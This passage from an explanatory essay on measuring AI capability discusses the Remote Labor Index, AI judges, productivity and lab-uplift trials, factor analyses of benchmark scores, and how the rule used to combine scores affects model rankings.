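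A model can score 3% and still meet most of the criteria. If each task had 20 independent criteria and a model met each one 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 on about 3% of tasks. A client might accept a report that misses one minor point, so the share of usable work is probably higher than 3%.

The kinds of mistakes a model makes matter as much as their number. The Decoder reports that weaker models overlook relevant files or produce unusable results, which a reader soon notices. Stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that only emerge from combining several sources. A reviewer may have to go back through the same sources to find such a mistake.

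Suppose a report takes a person eight hours to write and a model's draft takes two hours to check. If 35% of the drafts are acceptable and the person has to start over on the rest, the average time per report is 2 + 0.65 × 8 = 7.2 hours, a saving of only 10%. If the person can instead repair a bad draft in three hours, the average falls to about four hours. Partial credit is therefore a reasonable measure of how useful a model is as an assistant when its mistakes are easy to find and fix, but a poor measure of whether it can do the work alone.

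### Freelance projects that clients had paid for

Most projects in the Remote Labor Index are work that freelancers had already done for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, built the index. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers, collected 550 projects and kept 240 after checking and cleaning them. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Half took a person more than 11.5 hours. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633.

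A model receives the client's brief and project files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where the model's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy the rubric items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. The loss occurred at the proxy step because no rubric item described the missing quality.

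When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent automated 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Scale AI found that agents were good at creating something from a simple prompt but bad at complex editing and at following precise briefs with many steps. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything.

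By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the figure as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, a gap of only five projects that could easily be due to chance. Fable's lead over both models is harder to attribute to chance.

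The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. The judge was an agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted its threshold so that its acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3% for four earlier models, then used it on two new ones:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
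| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be an identical order). But it accepted two to three times as much work from the new models as people did. These results could help a buyer choose the better model, but not help a company decide whether to send the work to clients unchecked.

An AI judge can overrate a design if it looks only at the pictures. One task asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to discover this, and current agents are still weak at using 3D software.

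### Why similar tests give such different scores

In February 2026, Epoch AI reviewed three benchmarks that are meant to measure economically valuable work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, compare the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, and with OpenAI's GDPval:

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
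| Tasks | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing |
| Origin | Real projects | Written by professionals and made harder for AI | Written by professionals |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | People compare the result with a professional's | AI checks the result against a rubric | People compare the result with a professional's |
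| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The same model can score very differently on two benchmarks that compare AI with professionals and aim to measure valuable work. Graders considered GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a professional's on 71% of GDPval tasks, but on only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. GDPval tasks mostly involve writing text and office documents, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects often require video, 3D models or music, which AI handles less well.

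The Center for AI Safety found that, within the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on projects that take people longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

Brand and Burnham's main reservation about all three benchmarks is that the model gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. It can't ask the client what an ambiguous request means, show a draft or respond to criticism, and it doesn't have to consider the company's other projects and policies. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the information the task requires. APEX-Agents includes irrelevant and duplicate files, but its makers added them deliberately, and Brand and Burnham can't tell how closely the result resembles a real office.

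Freelancers often work from a self-contained brief, so using self-contained tasks is a less serious limitation for the Remote Labor Index than for a test of office jobs. But the index leaves out projects that require contact with other people, because they could not be made into a repeatable test. Brand and Burnham conclude that a perfect score on any of these benchmarks would not mean that AI could replace a profession. They expect that AI with such a score would change the work as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking.

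### Progress over time and weak set-ups

Brand and Burnham nonetheless expect usefulness to rise along with scores on these benchmarks, and the evidence from 2026 supports them. For example, OpenAI measured how often agents completed its own research tasks without human help. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they completed 23% of tasks in that two-to-four-hour range in March and 46% in October. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%. The models' benchmark scores rose over the same months, and so did results on the Remote Labor Index.

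This is compatible with the ECI's failure to separate the two leading models in November. Models released a year apart differ so much that even a crude test usually ranks them correctly, but the best models of the same month are close together, and their particular strengths and weaknesses matter more. Similarly, height predicts arithmetic skill quite well among children between five and fifteen, because older children are both taller and better taught, but it predicts almost nothing within a single class.

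Success also varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models, but only 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. The company found that seemingly complete work could still contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

Scores on realistic tasks can also be too low. In the first Remote Labor Index tests, models worked under conditions in which a freelancer would also have done badly. They had one hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, and much of the software they needed wasn't installed. Brand and Burnham point out that programs such as Photoshop do not run on the Linux computers that some of the agents used. In another set-up, the agents had to use a separate model, Veo 3, to make videos, and their results suffered because Veo 3 had trouble with written text.

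The models worked under much better conditions in the July tests. Each had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, if needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. The usual budget was $50 per project, but Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more to run. These conditions therefore explain part of the rise from 2.5% to about 16%, though probably not the largest part, since Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the software and time limits.

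### Trials that measure the outcome

Even a benchmark that perfectly copies a work task measures only what the model does alone. Most people use AI as an assistant, and whether it helps them depends on how they use it. Researchers can measure its effect directly in a controlled trial by randomly choosing which people can use AI, or for which tasks, and comparing the results.

METR's best-known trial took place in early 2025, when scores on coding benchmarks were already rising fast. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it, a slowdown that the benchmark scores had not indicated.

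That result comes from tools that are long out of date. In February 2026, METR published estimates from a larger follow-up with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took about 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably greater, because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial missed some of the work where AI helps most. As models improve, this kind of trial gets harder to run because fewer people are willing to work without AI.

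Language models do well on written questions about biology lab work, which has led to concern that they could help untrained people carry out dangerous procedures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference well within chance.

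The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps, and more of its members succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), although that difference could also be chance. As with the office work, partial progress was much more common than complete success. Only about nine of the 153 people finished the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. For a typical task, the estimates ranged from a success rate about a quarter lower with AI to one more than two and a half times as high. The trial used models from mid-2025, so we can't tell from it how much the models of late 2026 would help a novice.

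## Do a model's abilities rise and fall together?

A single capability number makes the most sense if models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything else. Psychologists have studied whether this is true of people for more than a century, and AI researchers now apply their methods to benchmark scores. Across models of very different quality, abilities mostly do rise and fall together.

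### The evidence for a general ability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests were different. He proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, caused this pattern. Statisticians measure the strength of such a pattern with a *correlation*, which is 1 if the scores on two tests rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no such relationship, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Among people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

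Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, knowledge and reasoning. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. Epoch AI compared how a wider range of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories, such as math and coding, ranked models about as similarly as benchmarks from the same category.

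Ilić and Gignac estimated that a general factor accounted for 66% of the differences between models' test scores, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people. When the 12 results are added up, the peculiarities of individual tests largely cancel out. About 94% of the variation in the total then reflects the general factor, which is probably the best statistical argument for using one number.

The pattern may be stronger in models partly because they don't get tired, so testers can give them hundreds of questions, which makes luck less important. But the average correlation was 0.63 among the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, so long tests are not the whole explanation. Ilić and Gignac also point out that their tests were less varied than a full set of human intelligence tests. For example, none measured spatial ability. This lack of variety may have made the general factor look larger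 than it is.

### How researchers look for a common factor

*Principal component analysis* condenses a large table of scores into a few numbers per model:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Put the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. This is the first component.
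3. Find the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first component, and continue in the same way.
4. Calculate each component's share of the total variance, which is a measure of how much the scores differ.

If all the benchmarks are equally correlated, there is a simple formula for the first component's share. With *k* benchmarks and a correlation of *r* between each pair,

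share of the first component = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

For 12 unrelated benchmarks, the share is 8%. It rises to 51% when the correlation between benchmarks is 0.47, which is typical of people, and to 75% when it is 0.73, the average among the language models.

*Factor analysis* is similar but assumes that something unobserved produces the scores. With one factor,

score on a benchmark = loading × factor + remainder

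In factor analysis, a benchmark's loading is how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The remainder contains whatever is peculiar to that benchmark, such as an awkward answer format. Principal component analysis doesn't separate out these peculiarities, so they end up in the components. Percentages of variance explained are therefore not directly comparable between the two methods.

Either method will find patterns even in random numbers. To decide how many components to keep, researchers often use *parallel analysis*. They repeat the calculation on random tables of the same size and keep only the components that are larger than those from the random tables.

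### Epoch AI's second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which then covered 39 benchmarks. The analysis included only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had several reasoning settings, Epoch AI used its best result. It filled in missing scores with estimates from the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

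The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and those on the main benchmarks were fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30, so the component is close to a plain average.

The second component was much smaller and only just exceeded what random data would produce. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work by an agent | 0.42 |
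| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from a picture | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

A model ranks high on this component if it is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected for its general level. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-ranking models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but Claude Fable 5.2's lead on Epoch AI's own office tasks in November 2026 fits the same pattern.

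### One ability, or many that improve together?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, but developers work on them all at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

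If there is one underlying ability, a high ECI is good evidence that a model will do well on tasks that nobody has tested. But if developers improve each ability separately, the same score is weak evidence about any task they have neglected.

Psychologists have had this argument about people. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes *g* as a statistical pattern from *g* as a real capacity that causes the pattern. The statistician Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern can arise without such a capacity. Suppose there are thousands of small, unrelated skills, all equally important, and each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests then share about half their skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the average correlation between tests in people, even though the example includes no general ability.

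Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data also supports this view, though training on such data might improve other abilities too. A better test would be to give models an unusual task that no developer had prepared for and see whether their results match their general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

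### How many factors are there?

Researchers have reached different answers about how many abilities lie behind the scores. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and *language modeling* (predicting the next word of ordinary text). Ilić and Gignac are often cited for finding only one factor.

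The two findings disagree less than they seem to. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found were positively correlated, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could account for part of each. Ilić and Gignac also needed more than one factor. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, but a model with only that factor fitted the data poorly. The model they accepted has a general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of very similar tests.

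The choice of tests explains some of the remaining difference. Burnell and colleagues included several tests of next-word prediction, which formed a separate factor. Ilić and Gignac had no such tests, so they could not have found that factor. Neither result is very secure. Burnell and colleagues' three-factor solution, based on only 29 models, scored 0.70 on a measure of fit for which researchers usually want at least 0.90, although a second method better suited to small samples gave similar factors.

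Later studies haven't settled how many factors there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind ten common benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor dominates, but up to three are larger than random data would produce. The researchers used three factors, but found that using more or fewer sometimes predicted scores better.

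| Study | Data | Share of the largest factor | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | 33% | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A dataset called WILD | Almost 70% | 3 |

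The 33% in the first row does not mean that abilities were much less related in that study. Researchers often *rotate* factors to make them easier to interpret, which spreads the shared variance among them. Rotation changes the size of each factor but not how well the factors together reproduce the scores.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested six possible structures for models' abilities, using more than 4,000 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered six benchmarks. They preferred a general factor plus a narrower one for each benchmark. They compared how well each structure predicted answers left out of the analysis, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The preferred structure scored 0.95 and the general factor alone scored 0.90, so a single number accounted for most of the improvement over chance.

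The narrower factors still matter because training can move them in opposite directions. Hardy and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions did better on a test of that skill than their general level would suggest, but worse on a test of "soft", or informal, reasoning. Burnell and colleagues had earlier found that such training was associated with better reasoning and worse next-word prediction. Neither study was an experiment, so other differences between the models could explain these results.

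### An index with four axes

A single scale of ability is much harder to defend when the comparison includes people. Science and engineering graduates score about 98% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, skilled people from other fields score about 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many models instead score higher on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI.

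The ECI equation assumes a single order of difficulty, so it cannot fit both the human results and those of a model that scores above 50% on GPQA Diamond and below 50% on ARC-AGI. Because a score above 50% means that capability exceeds difficulty, the human results imply that GPQA Diamond is harder than ARC-AGI, while the model's results imply the reverse.

A four-axis version of the index, published in September 2026, therefore gives every person or model four abilities, θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>4</sub>. For each benchmark,

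expected score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a*<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>θ<sub>3</sub> + *a*<sub>4</sub>θ<sub>4</sub> − *d*)

Here *c* is the score from guessing, *d* is the difficulty, σ is the logistic function and the *a*s are how much each ability counts. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

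- fluid intelligence (ARC-AGI and other puzzles)
- scientific knowledge and reasoning (GPQA, FrontierMath)
- agentic capabilities (the Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro)
- legacy question answering (older tests that models have largely mastered)

In August 2026, the best models scored above every human group in science but still below human experts in fluid intelligence. The fluid intelligence result may already be out of date, because GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September.

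To test the extra axes, the researchers left out some scores and measured how much probability each version of the index assigned to the true values. The log probability was about 1,000 higher with four axes than with one, with a standard error of 33, which is far too large a difference to be chance. But the comparison included the human results and the benchmarks that people find easy, which a single axis fits especially badly. Some of the improvement comes from fitting the human results better, and the gain for models alone may be much smaller.

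The four-axis index also needs more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six, from which the calculation has to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs arrived at two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore added two assumptions:

- More expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones on every axis. For instance, specialists in a field are at least as good as skilled generalists.
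- Each new release in a family of models is probably better than the one before, though strong evidence can override this.

With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same axes, but four placed the human groups differently. Assuming that new releases improve also makes the index poor evidence on whether abilities rise together. Where a recent model has few scores, that assumption may be why its abilities rise together in the results. No leading model had taken any of the eight tests that best define the legacy axis, so the positions of recent models on that axis come from the assumptions.

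### Is the general factor just model size?

Unlike people, language models have a size that their developers choose, usually measured by the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Larger models tend to be better at most things, so a general factor could reflect size.

Kearns tested this on 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to recognizing sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. In a standard five-factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the communal variance, which is the share of the differences in scores that the five factors explain together. Model size explained about 47% of the variation in this factor, even though the analysis did not use size. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size and not a real capability.

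As an alternative, Kearns proposes a *structured capabilities model*, in which size affects several capabilities and these in turn affect the scores:

capability = *w* × log(size) + a part specific to the model

transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

The transformation allows for guessing and for the S-shaped curve that scores follow as capability rises. Three large factors in this factor model account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns associates them with simple counting and parsing, intuition about meaning (as in sarcasm), and tracking changing facts over several steps.

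Transforming the scores was enough to break up the dominant factor. When Kearns fitted a version with the transformed scores and no information about size, its three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the model that takes size into account.

Model size also leaves much of the pattern unexplained. After Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, a level about as high as the correlation between mental tests in people.

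Kearns then used the model to predict the highest scores on each task from the lower scores and the results on other tasks. Its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

A general factor could be a useful summary even if it followed model size perfectly. If larger models are better at nearly everything, size is a reason that abilities rise together. Hardy and colleagues interpret the connection this way. In their data, the general factor rose reliably with size, while most of the narrower factors hardly depended on size.

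### Models released at the same time

Release date can produce a high correlation even when models of the same age have opposite strengths. Suppose two developers each release a model in three successive generations:

| Generation | Model | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| 1 | B | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | A | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | B | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| 3 | A | 80 | 90 | 85 |
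| 3 | B | 90 | 80 | 85 |

Across all six models, the correlation between the two abilities is 0.92. The first component accounts for 96% of the variance, so a researcher might reasonably conclude that one number is enough. Yet within each generation the correlation is −1, because the model that is better at one ability is worse at the other. (Two models can only give a correlation of 1 or −1 if they differ on both abilities, so the telling fact is that it is negative all three times.)

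The average measures progress from one generation to the next very well, but it can't help someone choose between the two current models, because both average 85. All of the difference between them is in the 4% of the variance that the average doesn't capture.

Real models are much less extreme. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that release date explained about half the variation in the largest factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, slightly less than the drop the researchers had set in advance as their threshold. When they analyzed base models instead of separate configurations, the drop was larger and passed the threshold.

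Krakauer made a similar adjustment to the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. A model that was unusually good at one benchmark for its release date was still usually good at the others.

Krakauer also compared models within shorter periods, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding:

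| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the decline as growing specialization, particularly after the first reasoning models appeared. Four models are too few to establish that, and there is a simpler explanation. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability with standard deviation *G* and an unrelated specific ability with standard deviation *S*. Then

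correlation between two benchmarks = *G*² / (*G*² + *S*²)

If *S* is 5 points and the models differ widely in general ability, with *G* at 20, the correlation is 0.94. If the models are similar in general ability, with *G* at 3, the correlation is only 0.26, even though the models are no more specialized. Correlations also fall when most models score close to the maximum on a test, because the small differences that remain are largely chance.

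Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks, found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialization. But removing the first component from *k* equally correlated benchmarks always leaves correlations of −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.25 for five, so the negative average is about what one would expect without any specialization. The exceptions are more informative. Scores on hard mathematics and science questions still rose together, as did scores on simple arithmetic and coding.

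The broad order of models is also more reliable than the order at the top. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by the general factor, after adjusting for influences such as who had submitted each model. The new order was broadly similar to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1% remained in the top 1%.

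## How much does a ranking depend on the rule that combines the scores?

If one model beats another on every test, any reasonable way of combining the scores puts it first. The choice of rule matters when each model leads on some of the tests, which is common among the best models of the same month. Suppose model A scores 90, 90 and 30 on three tests, and model B scores 68 on all three. There are several common ways to compare them:

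- The *arithmetic mean* is the ordinary average. Add the *n* scores and divide by *n*.
- For the *geometric mean*, multiply the scores and take the *n*th root.
- For the *harmonic mean*, add up 1/score for every test and divide *n* by the total.
- The *mean rank* is the average of a model's places on the tests.
- The *pairwise win rate* is the share of its comparisons that a model wins, with one comparison for each rival on each test.

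| Rule | Model A (90, 90, 30) | Model B (68, 68, 68) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 68 | A |
| Geometric mean | 62.4 | 68 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 54 | 68 | B |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.67 | A |
| Pairwise win rate | 67% | 33% | A |

A needs 24 points on its worst test to tie with B under the arithmetic mean, 39 under the geometric mean and 46 under the harmonic mean. Under the two rules that use ranks, A would lead even if it scored zero on that test.

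### Can strength in one ability make up for weakness in another?

With the arithmetic mean, ten extra points on one test cancel out ten missing points on another, however low the weaker score already is. The geometric mean treats equal percentage changes as equal, so adding one point to a score of 30 raises the mean about three times as much as adding one point to a score of 90. With the harmonic mean, it raises the mean about nine times as much.

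Each of these assumptions is right for some purpose. If the three tests represent separate kinds of jobs that arrive equally often, the arithmetic mean is the share of jobs the model will complete. If every job requires all three abilities and failures are independent, A completes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 24% of jobs and B completes 0.68³ = 31%. The geometric mean always ranks models in the same order as this product. The harmonic mean suits speeds, because a worker who is very slow at one third of a job takes a long time over the whole job, even if the rest goes quickly.

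All three belong to one family, the power means:

*M*<sub>p</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here the *s*'s are the scores, and *p* controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. The result is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* falls without limit. A and B tie when *p* is about 0.7.

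### An average as a definition of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI with the breadth of human abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to make it precise. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they divide cognition into ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each domain counts for 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. These are the results as percentages of the maximum in each domain:

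| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **27** | **57** |

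GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage because it couldn't retain new information between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which is hard to reconcile with taking an average.

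Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the totals so that high scores in some domains make up less for low scores in others. The proposed score averages the power mean over all values of the exponent *p* from −1 to 1. Fourati started from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the current version of the definition.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
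|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Power mean with *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The fall from 58% to 24% comes almost entirely from the zero for memory storage. Fourati also considers an imaginary model that has GPT-5's scores except for a 30% on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is only three points higher, but its average over the whole range of *p* is about 55%.

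The 24% also depends on an arbitrary number. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of a perfect score. Replacing them with 1% of a perfect score instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to 39% and its final score from 24% to about 36%, even though no memory test is precise enough to distinguish the two values.

Fourati supports the lower figure by noting that it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test on which one version of the model scored about 18%. This is weak evidence, because the score depends on how hard the test's makers chose to make the puzzles, and an easier set would have given a result closer to 58%.

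One practical advantage of the arithmetic mean is that it rises when a model improves in any domain. Under the harmonic mean, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero, although GPT-5 is far better at mathematics and reasoning. If the overall score were just the lowest domain score, it would not change until memory storage improved.

The choice of mean cannot affect whether a system counts as AGI. No domain score can exceed 100%, so every mean reaches 100% only when all ten domains do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also interprets the definition as requiring a system to match an educated adult in every domain, and describes the weights as discretionary choices that need to be disclosed. The choice of mean affects only how far away AGI appears to be, and a reader who sees "57%" may well conclude that more than half the work is done.

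The same problem recurs inside each domain. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning is a weighted average of scores that include full marks for deduction and planning and zero for inferring an unstated rule from feedback. Fourati combines the same scores with a weighted geometric mean and gets 19%.

The choice of mean can also reverse the order of two real models. Fourati reproduces scores that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13 of them and had a higher arithmetic mean (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 against 42.3). The main reason was ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude scored 36.2.

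On MathArena Apex, a very hard mathematics test, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0 and Claude 1.6. In a geometric mean, this difference counts as much as one between 60 and 96, though a gap of 0.6 points may be luck. Rules that penalize low scores therefore need accurate measurements at the bottom of the scale, where a model gets so few answers right that chance has the largest effect.

### Counting places instead of points

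All of the means require scores on a common scale, so you can't sensibly average a percentage of correct answers with a response time in seconds. Ranks avoid this problem because a model's third place in accuracy and fifth place in speed are on the same scale.

Mean rank and pairwise win rate are two forms of the same rule. If there are *m* models and no ties, a model in place *r* beats *m* − *r* of its *m* − 1 rivals, so

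win rate = (*m* − mean rank) / (*m* − 1)

Replacing scores with ranks can change a leaderboard substantially. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) tried several voting rules on GLUE, an older benchmark of language understanding with 30 entries, including a human baseline. The human baseline rose by up to 13 places. It had the best result on several tasks, and rules that reward first places ranked it second overall. Every rule kept the same system at the top of GLUE, but on its successor, SuperGLUE, three rules put a different system first than the arithmetic mean did.

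Because ranks depend on which other models take part, a newcomer can even change the order of two models already in the comparison. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, construct an example with nine tasks:

| Tasks | Order of three models | Order after a fourth joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 5 to 7 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
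| 8 and 9 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

At first X and Y win ten comparisons each and tie for first place. When W joins, Y beats it on all nine tasks and X beats it on only six, so Y now leads by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of X and Y on each task has not changed.

Adding a model to a ranking by average place can reverse the order of two others. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on the world history questions of MMLU by their average place in accuracy, response time and length of output. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it moved Claude down a place on speed but left GPT-3.5 where it was. Claude fell to fifth overall, just behind GPT-3.5. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

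### Arrow's theorem

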